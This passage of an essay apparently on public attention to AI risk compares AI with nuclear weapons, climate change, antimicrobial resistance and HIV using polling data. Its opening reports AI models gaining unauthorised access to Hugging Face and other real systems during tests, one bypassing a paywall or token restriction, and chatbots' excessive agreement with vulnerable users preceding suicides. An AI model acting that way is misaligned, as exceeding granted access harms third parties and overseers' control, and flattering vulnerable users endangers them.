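By late 2026 AI had caused enough visible harm to partly test the argument. The deaths of young chatbot users are the harms most like those of an outbreak. The victims have been publicly named, and some of their parents have sued AI companies. If Anyone Builds It describes high-profile cases in 2025 in which chatbots' excessive agreement with vulnerable users led to psychosis and suicide, and reports that the problem persisted months later.

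It contrasts this with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and they changed the design. AI companies usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong inside it. So even when the victim is known, nobody can identify a cause as definite as a virus.

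The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a much clearer case of AI acting outside human control, but its effects were modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and informed the police. It did not yet know which AI model had carried out the attack and assumed that someone had misused one. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out during a test.

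This was the kind of misattribution that Elmore fears, but it lasted days instead of years. The correction depended on OpenAI, which had noticed suspicious activity on its own network and connected it to the attack. If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet, people might still think the incident was an ordinary crime.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, whereas Gwern had expected developers to dismiss such events as bugs. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed some training of its most advanced systems. A warning shot can therefore change what an AI company does before any government acts. The incident also "prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). But some readers who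 commented on Hugging Face's own account compared it to a *Terminator* film, and others asked what hardware they would need to defend themselves.

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some of them on American government websites. One model, for instance, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and another bypassed a restriction on data that required payment or an access token. The company called the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases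 much less severe than the earlier ones. It did not name the organisations affected, partly at their own request, so the public could not identify a victim even though AI was clearly responsible.

Far more people probably expect AI to eliminate jobs than have heard of these incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. This is still mostly a fear of future harm, and a person who loses a job often cannot tell whether AI was the reason.

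Data centres are easier to see, and a Quinnipiac academic said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". In late September a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults found that 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21 percent supported one, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Opposition was 65 percent in Quinnipiac's March poll. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar Gallup result from the spring, with seven in ten opposed and 48 percent strongly opposed.

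The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that politicians from both parties across the country had reversed their positions on data centres. In Pennsylvania, 56 percent of voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro's overall performance, but only 24 percent approved of how he was handling data centres. He then announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation. He and his Republican opponent each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for data centres.

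### Whether these harms draw attention to catastrophic risk

The AI harms with the most identifiable victims look least like a loss of human control. A lawsuit over a teenager's death, for example, may lead to better protection for children without affecting unreleased research models. The incidents that most resemble a loss of control have hurt hardly anyone. The Hugging Face incident did involve an unreleased research model, but the theft of some credentials doesn't frighten many voters.

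Opposition to data centres provides the best evidence on whether concern about a visible harm spreads. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. Their broader views of AI stayed stable, so the local harm had apparently made people neither more nor less worried about AI in general. This is evidence against both the hope that such harms will draw attention to the larger danger and the fear that they will distract from it.

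People who oppose data centers give mostly local reasons. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). However, the survey offered only these reasons, so respondents could not cite opposition to AI itself. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the past year.

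A June poll suggests that some opponents do care about AI safety. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that 57 percent of likely voters would keep out a data centre without AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would keep out one with safety guardrails. But the institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people may prefer almost any project with safeguards to the same project without them. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres also weakens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage.

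If companies do pay, the opposition could fade much as attention to Ebola did when cases fell, but the chance that someone loses control of the AI running in those data centres would not change. Until then, even opposition only about electricity can slow AI down a little. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres by the time of the Annenberg survey.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But a computer scientist at the university said they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. This fits Sunstein's point about villains, since a criminal is easier to picture than a system that nobody controls.

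Whether attention to everyday harm is a distraction also depends on which of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses is right. If catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, limiting manipulation and cyberattacks reduces the risk directly. If it comes abruptly from a frontier model, such limits help much less, unless they also give governments some power over the companies that build these models. A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would be useful in both cases, because it could cover a teenager's death as well as an agent breaking into another company's systems.

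## Other dangers that kept growing

If a danger holds people's attention for as long as it keeps growing, earlier dangers that kept growing should have held it too. Nuclear weapons, climate change, antimicrobial resistance and HIV allow a rough test of this, because none of them ended the way an outbreak does. The first three grew for decades, at least by some measures. HIV kills fewer people now than it did twenty years ago, but it never went away, and governments kept paying for treatment far longer than we would expect from the cycle of panic and neglect.

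### Nuclear weapons after the test ban

In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965, only 16 percent did. The historian Boyer (1984) tried to explain the change in *From Activism to Apathy*.

Americans had good reasons to fear nuclear weapons. In 1954 a series of hydrogen-bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, and in 1959 radioactive strontium began to turn up in wheat and milk. After a confrontation over Berlin in 1961, the government handed out 35 million copies of a civil-defence booklet. The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but the next spring's drew 25, and the group disbanded.

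The nuclear arsenals kept growing. The warhead counts below come from CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, which reproduces estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. Most of the signs of attention come from Boyer, and the size of the 1982 protest comes from the International Disarmament Institute.

| Year | Warheads worldwide | Attention in the United States |
|---|---|---|
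| 1959 | 16,553 | 64% name war as the most urgent problem |
| 1965 | 38,458 | 16% do |
| 1969 | 38,274 | 2% list nuclear war among the top two or three problems; 63% list Vietnam |
| 1973 | 45,455 | A sociologist who studies students calls the bomb "a dead issue" |
| 1982 | 58,629 | 750,000 to 1 million people protest in New York |
| 1986 | 70,481 | The protest movement has been losing strength since 1984 |

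The polls asked different questions, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but the fall is too large for differences in wording to explain. The number of articles about nuclear weapons in American magazines also dropped steeply after 1963.

A defender of the renewal argument could argue that people may respond to how fast a danger is growing, since the number of warheads grew tenfold between 1955 and 1963, when fear was high, and by only 13 percent over the next six years. But the total rose by another 43 percent between 1970 and 1980, and for most of that decade hardly anyone seemed to care. Americans also couldn't follow the count as it rose. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, were still complaining of excessive secrecy half a century later. Most of the growth after 1966 was Soviet, and the American stockpile had shrunk by about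 a quarter by 1980.

### Boyer's five explanations

Boyer gives five reasons for the decline. Treaties persuaded people that the risk had fallen. After the tests moved underground, people found the weapons hard to picture. The promise of cheap electricity and medical wonders from nuclear power made people less afraid of the bomb. Specialists took over nuclear strategy and offered the comforting theory that each side's ability to retaliate would deter the other. Finally, the Vietnam War and the New Left, a radical student movement, drew activists to other causes.

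The escalation in Vietnam, the nuclear power programme and the promotion of deterrence theory may have kept attention low, but they came too late to explain why it began to fall. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already describing a changed public mood in January 1964. The major American escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, the nuclear power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was publicly promoting deterrence theory in 1967. Vietnam did draw a few activists away sooner. In the autumn of 1963, students at the University of Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue to organise a rally against the war.

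That leaves the treaty, which suggested that governments were getting the arms race under control and also ended the explosions and fallout that had kept the subject in the news. No one can now separate these two effects. The impression of control was largely wrong, since the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But relations between the superpowers had also improved, and Boyer accepts that people had some rational grounds to think war was less likely. The danger may therefore not have grown as steadily as the arsenals did.

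Boyer's evidence that nuclear power calmed Americans is weaker. He quotes officials and magazines that praised the peaceful uses of atomic energy, including a 1967 speech entitled "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" that never mentioned weapons. These quotations show what Americans heard, but not how they reacted.

The evidence on Vietnam is much better. At a board meeting in July 1966, SANE, the largest of the groups that had campaigned against nuclear tests, put disarmament ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Three years later it dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Its director thought disarmament mattered more, but saw no choice but to focus on the war while it continued. The war was killing people every week and students faced the draft, whereas nuclear war was only a possibility.

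Boyer also finds two popular explanations insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, and others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both may be true, but they applied as much in 1960 as in 1970, so neither can explain why attention fell between those years. By the same test, the claim that people cannot face the idea of extinction does not explain why political alarm about AI was higher in 2023 than in 2025.

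### The freeze movement

Attention to nuclear weapons revived at the end of the 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and the return of the Cold War. If so, three of Boyer's five causes had reversed. People became afraid again without seeing explosions, since nuclear tests were still underground. The end of the Vietnam War was not enough by itself, because the last Americans left Saigon in 1975 and the revival took several more years.

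The revival also needed organisers. In late 1979 Randall Forsberg, who ran a small research institute, began drafting a call for both superpowers to stop making nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 that would begin with the peace groups and then seek wider backing. Some of the funding came before the movement drew large crowds. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant* reports that three foundations spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. Meyer, who studies protest movements, argues that an issue's visibility is not necessarily connected to its urgency, and that activists have occasionally, with extraordinary effort, brought nuclear weapons to the wider public's attention.

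The movement weakened after President Reagan's re-election in 1984, two years before the number of warheads peaked. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* suggests that the movement's own success was partly responsible. Between 1981 and 1985, support for higher military spending fell from 61 to 16 percent, and Reagan returned to arms negotiations. People may then have felt that someone was dealing with the problem, much as they had in 1963.

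Even in the 1980s, the typical American seldom thought or worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, according to a review of more than 50 studies, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986). Yet in one local survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and nationally most did not expect to survive one. About 77 percent supported a nuclear freeze by both sides. Fiske compares the typical person to a friend of hers with cancer who believes that nothing she does will change her odds, and so goes on with her normal life. Support for a freeze had held firm since 1945, even as public attention rose and fell between the alarm of the 1950s and the silence of the 1970s.

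The danger from nuclear weapons is growing again. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, to 9,745. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the total, which includes retired warheads, to start rising after its long decline. Private money to reduce the danger is so scarce that losing one donor leaves a serious gap. After the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field, Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) put the shortfall at about $5 million a year.

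### Climate change and the finite pool of worry

Many Americans worry about climate change, but very few name it as the country's most important problem. *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that 44 percent of Americans told Gallup in March 2026 that they worried about it "a great deal", the third-highest figure since Gallup began asking in 1989. When Gallup asked in September what the country's most important problem was, 1 percent named the environment or climate, the same share as in every month since April (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

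The danger from climate change has certainly grown. The world was about 1.5°C warmer in 2024 than in the late nineteenth century. News coverage has been much less steady, with peaks around events such as the 2009 Copenhagen summit. One possible explanation is that people soon stop remarking on weather that has become usual, as the study of tweets about temperature found. Another is that climate change competes with people's other worries.

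Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, warned that raising concern about global warming might lower concern about other risks. The idea that people can worry only so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one, became known as the "finite pool of worry". According to the Climate Institute's *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change*, the idea gained attention after the 2008 financial crisis.

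Covid-19 was a good test of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, because a huge new worry arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the climate. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, found that as worry about the virus rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell but worry about them did not, so the limit seems to be on attention rather than worry. The published version, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Bosetti and Weber), compared people's self-reported worry and attention with activity on Twitter and in the news.

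This matches Fiske's account of nuclear war, and it is a problem for the renewal argument, which in its simple form treats AI as the only danger in the news. A new AI system that would have dominated the news in a quiet month may pass almost unnoticed during a war or a recession. The finding is also partly reassuring. People who stop thinking about AI for a while probably still find it worrying, so an organiser who reaches them later does not have to start from nothing.

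Weber suggested making the future consequences of warming more vivid, for instance by simulating its effects on people's home regions. Boyer describes an earlier attempt of this kind, in which two sociologists in 1970 showed students a film about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students became more opposed to nuclear war, but the researchers tested them immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

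A growing danger can also divide people. American opinion on climate change became more polarised while the scientific evidence was growing stronger. Weber and Stern's *Public Understanding of Climate Change in the United States* (2011) attributes this to the difficulty of the subject, people's usual ways of understanding things, and a continuing political struggle over how to present it. The division has lasted through hotter summers because people disagree about what they are seeing. In a 2026 Pew survey of 3,524 adults, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked. Only a fifth of Republicans thought that climate change was already harming people.

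US climate funding has depended on which party held power. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022, even though few voters named climate as their top priority. It repealed much of the law in 2025, and there was not enough public pressure to protect it.

In the same Gallup survey of March 2026, 46 percent worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, according to UPI (2026). This concern hardly existed a few years ago, but it is now level, within the margin of error, with concern about climate change, which scientists have been warning about for decades.

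### Antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when microbes evolve so that the drugs used against them stop working. It comes closest of the four dangers to the renewal argument's worst case, because it already kills a great many people, is getting worse and still attracts little attention.

*Nearly 2 million deaths per year by 2050* summarises the main estimates of deaths involving resistant bacteria. In 2021 about 1.14 million people died who would probably have lived if the drugs had worked. Counting everyone who died with a resistant infection, whether or not the resistance made the difference, gives 4.71 million. The forecasts for 2050 on these two measures are 1.91 million and 8.22 million. The World Economic Forum's *Antimicrobial resistance now causes more deaths than HIV/AIDS and malaria worldwide* (2022) mentions that resistance has been compared to a pandemic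 that many people may not know is happening.

Part of the reason may be that the growth is so slow. A rise from 1.14 to 1.91 million deaths over 29 years is less than 2 percent a year, which nobody could notice without statistics. The deaths are also hard to recognise, since a family whose grandmother dies of pneumonia after an operation may never hear the word "resistance". And because patients either die or recover within weeks, they have little time to form a movement.

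The people who do campaign are mostly professionals. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), the first signatories of an appeal launched at Davos included a diagnostics company, a reinsurer, a Japanese alliance on resistance and an ethics council for Swedish pension funds. These are useful allies, but few of them can organize large street protests or make senators worry about reelection.

Funding to fight drug resistance has been slow to arrive. HEJNU's *World urged to fund fight against drug resistance as deaths rise* reports that until 2019 no dedicated fund existed to help countries tackle resistance across human, animal and environmental health, and that governments have since pledged to mobilise at least $100 million for national plans. Hospitals and research agencies spend more than this on the problem, but the pledge is still tiny for something that kills over a million people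 a year.

Public attention to antimicrobial resistance is harder to measure. The Harvard Global Health Education and Learning Incubator's *Protect Our Present, Secure Our Future* (2025) lists low awareness among the causes of high death rates in poorer countries. The CDC Foundation's *The Global Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a planned survey of what people in more than 140 countries know about the subject, but the foundation was still seeking money for it. Experts are probably right that attention is low, but they lack the long series of polls that exist for war and the climate.

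### HIV and the people who depended on the money

HIV is the main exception to the pattern of neglect, although its danger did not keep growing. AIDS deaths worldwide have fallen by more than half since about 2004. The number of people living with the virus has kept rising, to around 40 million, mainly because treatment keeps them alive.

American funding to fight AIDS grew as deaths from the disease fell. KFF's *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* describes the programme that President George W. Bush started in 2003. Congress gave it $1.9 billion in its first full year and $6 billion in 2026, and its total funding has exceeded $130 billion. Public attention to HIV in the United States had declined after effective treatment arrived in 1996, so it cannot explain the increase.

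Patients had organised long before. Activists founded ACT UP in New York in 1987 and pressed the government to test and approve drugs faster. People with HIV could campaign for years, first because the disease usually took years to kill and later because the drugs worked, and they had something definite to ask for. Once a government starts paying for treatment, every budget affects identifiable people who will fall ill if the payments stop. An outbreak response has no such group behind it when cases reach zero, and neither does an office that tests AI models.

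Even so, the HIV response increasingly depended on American money. Managed Healthcare Executive's *KFF-UNAIDS report shows sharp drop in funding for the HIV response* (2026) reports that funding from other donor governments had fallen by half since 2011. In 2025, American spending fell from $6.7 billion to $4.6 billion. Total donor funding dropped by a quarter, to $6.2 billion, which was below the level of the years before 2008, according to CIDRAP's *Reports detail scope, impact of global HIV funding cuts*.

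Congress had not voted for most of this cut. It kept the programme's funding nearly unchanged for 2025 and 2026, and Health GAP's *Deadly Slowdown* (2026), a report by activists, accuses the administration of finding ways around that decision. CNN found that the White House budget office had released only about $2.9 billion of the $6 billion for 2025, although a congressional aide thought the documents listed some of the money under the following year. Congress was itself divided over the programme. At a House hearing on how to wind it down, a Republican member asked, "Are we going to fund this forever?" (Devex, *PEPFAR at crossroads*). The House bill for 2027 would cut the part that goes directly to other countries by 8 percent, according to the Bush Center's *Global Health Update* (2026).

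Organised supporters are still fighting for the programme. In a joint letter of July 2026, posted on the website of NACCHO (2026), an association of local health officials, they ask Congress to write into law a $2 billion transfer of PEPFAR money to the CDC. They cite a poll that found overwhelming support among voters. But the patients who would lose most live mainly in Africa and cannot vote in American elections. Commitment can last twenty years with little public attention, and an administration can then withdraw much of it in one year even if public opinion hasn't changed.

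### What the four cases have in common with AI

| | Nuclear weapons, 1963–1986 | Climate change | Antimicrobial resistance | HIV | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the danger grow? | Arsenals did; the chance of war rose and fell | Yes | Yes, slowly | Deaths have fallen, but the epidemic continues | Yes, very fast |
| Is its growth visible? | Hardly, once tests moved underground | Yes, but easy to get used to | Only in statistics | Yes, in case counts | Partly |
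| Is harm visible? | Little after the fallout ended | Yes, but people dispute the cause | Yes, but few recognise it | Yes | Some, but no catastrophe |
| Who profits? | Weapons contractors | Fossil-fuel companies and their customers | Sellers and heavy users of antibiotics | Drug makers, from treatment | AI companies, chip makers and users |
| Who is organised? | Peace groups, in two waves | Environmental groups and their opponents | Experts and some companies | Patients and health workers | Safety groups, opponents of data centres, the industry |
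| What happened to attention? | Collapsed, revived, faded | High concern, low salience | Apparently always low | Fell after treatment arrived | High concern, low salience |
| What happened to money for reducing the danger? | A few million dollars from foundations | Large, but changes with the government | Little | Large for two decades, then a sharp cut | Too recent to judge |

AI ranks low among Americans' concerns. In Gallup's monthly question, 1 percent of Americans or fewer named the advancement of computers and technology as the top problem during 2026. This category is a poor measure of concern about AI, since someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment".

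These cases count against the simplest form of the renewal argument. Nuclear weapons lost public attention even as the danger grew, and antimicrobial resistance has grown without ever getting that attention. Nor does a danger have to grow for commitment to last, since funding for HIV rose while deaths were falling. HIV and antimicrobial resistance are both infectious threats, and resistance now kills more people. Yet even after the cuts of 2025, donor governments gave HIV about 60 times as much in a year as they have pledged to mobilise for national plans against resistance. This is probably partly because HIV has more organised support, and partly because it has a clear remedy that governments can buy, whereas reducing resistance takes many small changes in hospitals, farms and sewers.

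Four cases cannot establish much more. The table compares them on seven points, so one row or another will fit almost any theory. The record is also mostly American. And choosing dangers that kept growing biases the comparison, because it leaves out dangers that people noticed early and dealt with. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Including such successes would make the comparison more favorable to the renewal argument.

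AI also differs from all four, mainly in how fast it changes. Between 1963 and 1980, the number of warheads grew by about 3 percent a year. Deaths from resistance are expected to grow by less than 2 percent a year, and the climate warms by a few hundredths of a degree a year. AI changes much faster, so people have less time to get used to it.

Most people who use AI see for themselves some of the ability that makes it dangerous. People use petrol and antibiotics every day too, but that doesn't show them how much the climate has warmed or how far antibiotic resistance has spread. Ordinary people had no direct experience of nuclear weapons, so they couldn't see for themselves how the weapons changed from year to year. Daily use should therefore make AI's growth harder to forget, but it could also make AI seem less frightening, as Boyer thinks nuclear power made the bomb seem.

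Job losses could make AI feel as immediate as the Vietnam War felt to students who faced the draft. In the 1960s, the war was a separate cause that drew attention away from the bomb. With AI, the same companies are behind both the job losses and the more distant threat, so a movement against job losses might at least be able to slow the more distant threat as well. Opposition to data centres suggests that this does not happen automatically.

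A lapse in attention is also more dangerous when the threat grows quickly. Americans largely ignored nuclear weapons for about fifteen years, and there was still time afterward for a movement to form, for Reagan to negotiate and for the arsenals to shrink. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, people who lose interest for even two or three years may return to a much larger danger.

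## What surveys show about concern over AI since 2022

Americans became less afraid of AI's most extreme risk in 2023 and 2024, while AI was improving quickly, but the fear returned in 2025. Over the same years, general unease about AI in daily life barely changed, and almost nobody named AI as the country's biggest problem. Both sides of the argument can therefore find support in the polls, depending largely on what pollsters asked.

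### Fear that AI will end the human race

YouGov, an online polling company, has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. On 3 April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43 percent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* puts the figure a year later at 36 percent of 1,110 adults. Concern then rose by six points between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). For 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern by ideology.

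| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The fall is more certain than the rise. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which the six-point rise barely exceeds. The ten-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 is well outside the margin of error because the April 2023 poll was so large.

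The June 2025 poll also differs from the earlier ones in covering only adult citizens rather than all adults. It also asked about deepfakes, lost creativity and other harms, and people who have just thought about several dangers may worry more about the next one. YouGov's respondents have all chosen to join its panel, and some pollsters distrust this method. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American opinion on AI and excluded all opt-in polls. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3 percent in a randomly recruited panel. Such a bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, provided it stays about the same from year to year.

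The question is ambiguous. Someone may be "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. The two kinds of concern could also change for different reasons. News of a stronger AI model might make people think extinction is more likely, but it could hardly change their view of how bad extinction would be.

### General concern stayed level

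Pew Research Center's surveys show no comparable dip in concern about AI in daily life. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 51, 50 and 52 percent in the next three years. Excitement fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 10 percent in 2023 and has stayed near there.

Pew changed its wording during this period. Roser points out that in 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples such as recognising speech or pictures, which may have sounded harmless. But the 2022 figure was only one point higher than in 2021, so the change probably doesn't explain the 14-point jump that followed. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much more likely cause.

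Since 2023 the series has fitted the renewal argument fairly well. In the simple model of renewed attention, regular shocks raise attention to a plateau and keep it there, which looks like what three years of level concern show. We would expect concern to fall steeply after an outbreak, and to decline more slowly if people became strongly habituated to the shocks.

A simpler possible explanation is that many people formed an opinion of AI in 2023 and kept it, as people do with nuclear power or genetically modified food. Their concern would then have stayed level without any new advance renewing it. To tell the two explanations apart, a pollster would have to question the same people shortly before and after a major advance. Yearly percentages cannot distinguish them, and can also hide changes in opposite directions, as they did with younger and older adults.

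Pew's question also offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 percent chose in 2026. People can become much more or less worried and still choose that answer.

### Britain's list of ways to go extinct

Since 2016, before ChatGPT was released, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share who chose robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016 and 7 percent in February 2022, then rose to 17 percent 15 months later, in 2023 (YouGov 2023). No other cause on the list gained support over those 15 months.

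The rise followed both the spread of ChatGPT and a statement by leading scientists and executives that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The poll came within weeks of the statement, so nobody can separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT. Between 2016 and early 2022, AI improved a great deal, mostly out of the public's sight, and the figure rose by only two points, so advances that people don't notice apparently do very little to alarm them.

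Even after the jump, Britons ranked AI far behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent). They were also no more likely than a year earlier to expect extinction within their lifetimes, so AI seems to account for a larger share of an existing fear. When YouGov asked what came to mind first about AI, 17 percent of Britons thought of an apocalypse, and 52 percent thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

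The share of Britons who thought the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 20 percentage points in a year, to 64 percent, about the same as for meteorites. For pandemics, the share was 87 percent in the year after most Covid-19 restrictions had ended. People can evidently keep supporting preparation for a threat after it has left the news.

### Why fear of extinction fell

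The fall in concern between 2023 and late 2024 does not fit the renewal argument well, because AI companies released much better models in that period. One possible explanation is that concern was unusually high at the start. YouGov's first American poll took place three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and less than two weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In that case, the later fall would be the ordinary fading that follows an alarm. The British figures support this explanation, because fear in Britain had risen abruptly by mid-2023.

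The date of the lowest figure may also matter. YouGov ran that poll from 27 November to 3 December 2024, just after reports that AI progress had stalled and before OpenAI announced o3. A defender of the renewal argument could say that people were responding sensibly to those reports. But the reports appeared mostly in the business and technology press, and many respondents had probably never read one. Concern was also still only 37 percent in March 2025, three months after o3 was announced.

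Habituation could also explain the decline, but in two polls people with more exposure to AI were more worried. In the late 2024 poll, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI feared it might end humanity, compared with 36 percent overall. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 percent of frequent users were concerned, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI. Yet in June 2025, 51 percent of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to benefit society, while 27 percent expected it to do harm. Familiarity may reduce people's worry about AI's everyday effects but not their fear of a catastrophe, or people with strong views about AI may use it more.

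Worry about jobs barely changed, so it cannot explain the fall. The share of American workers concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI was 35 percent in July 2023, 35 percent in March 2024, 34 percent in August 2024 and 35 percent in June 2025.

That leaves fading alarm as the most likely main cause. Concern fell while, by Amodei's account, political worry about AI was peaking and beginning to give way to enthusiasm for its opportunities. The fall was much smaller than the collapse in attention after an epidemic, since more than a third of Americans were still concerned at the lowest point, but it happened despite visible progress in AI.

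### Why it rose again

The rise in the spring of 2025 was part of a broader shift toward negative views of AI. In December 2024, 34 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative; by June 2025, 47 percent did. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five percentage points, and distrust of AI's accuracy rose by seven.

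A single frightening piece of news about extinction is unlikely to have moved so many answers by about the same amount. People may have become more negative about AI in general, or the June sample may have contained more pessimists. Worry about jobs is again a poor explanation, because the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025.

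Fear of job losses did grow later. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Pew's figures by age suggest that this affected general concern about AI:

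| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 and 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% → 73% | 39% → 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% → 74% | 47% → 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% → 72% | 56% → 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% → 63% | 59% → 59% |

Age groups with larger increases in the share expecting job losses also had larger increases in concern, or smaller falls. This comparison covers only four age groups, and people who have turned against AI may expect it to do all kinds of harm, including to jobs. Still, the pattern fits the idea that younger adults are reacting to a threat to their careers. If so, their growing concern is weak evidence of whether they fear losing control of AI, and it might stop growing if the job market improved.

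Politics is the other likely influence. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were worried about extinction. By September 2026 the share had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same product releases, incidents and warnings. If those were enough to raise concern, we would expect it to have risen among conservatives too.

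Other polls also find a gap between the parties, though its size varies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In Pew's June survey the gap was only seven points, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have reassured some of his supporters and alarmed his opponents. None of these polls tested this explanation, but opinion on climate change divided in a similar way.

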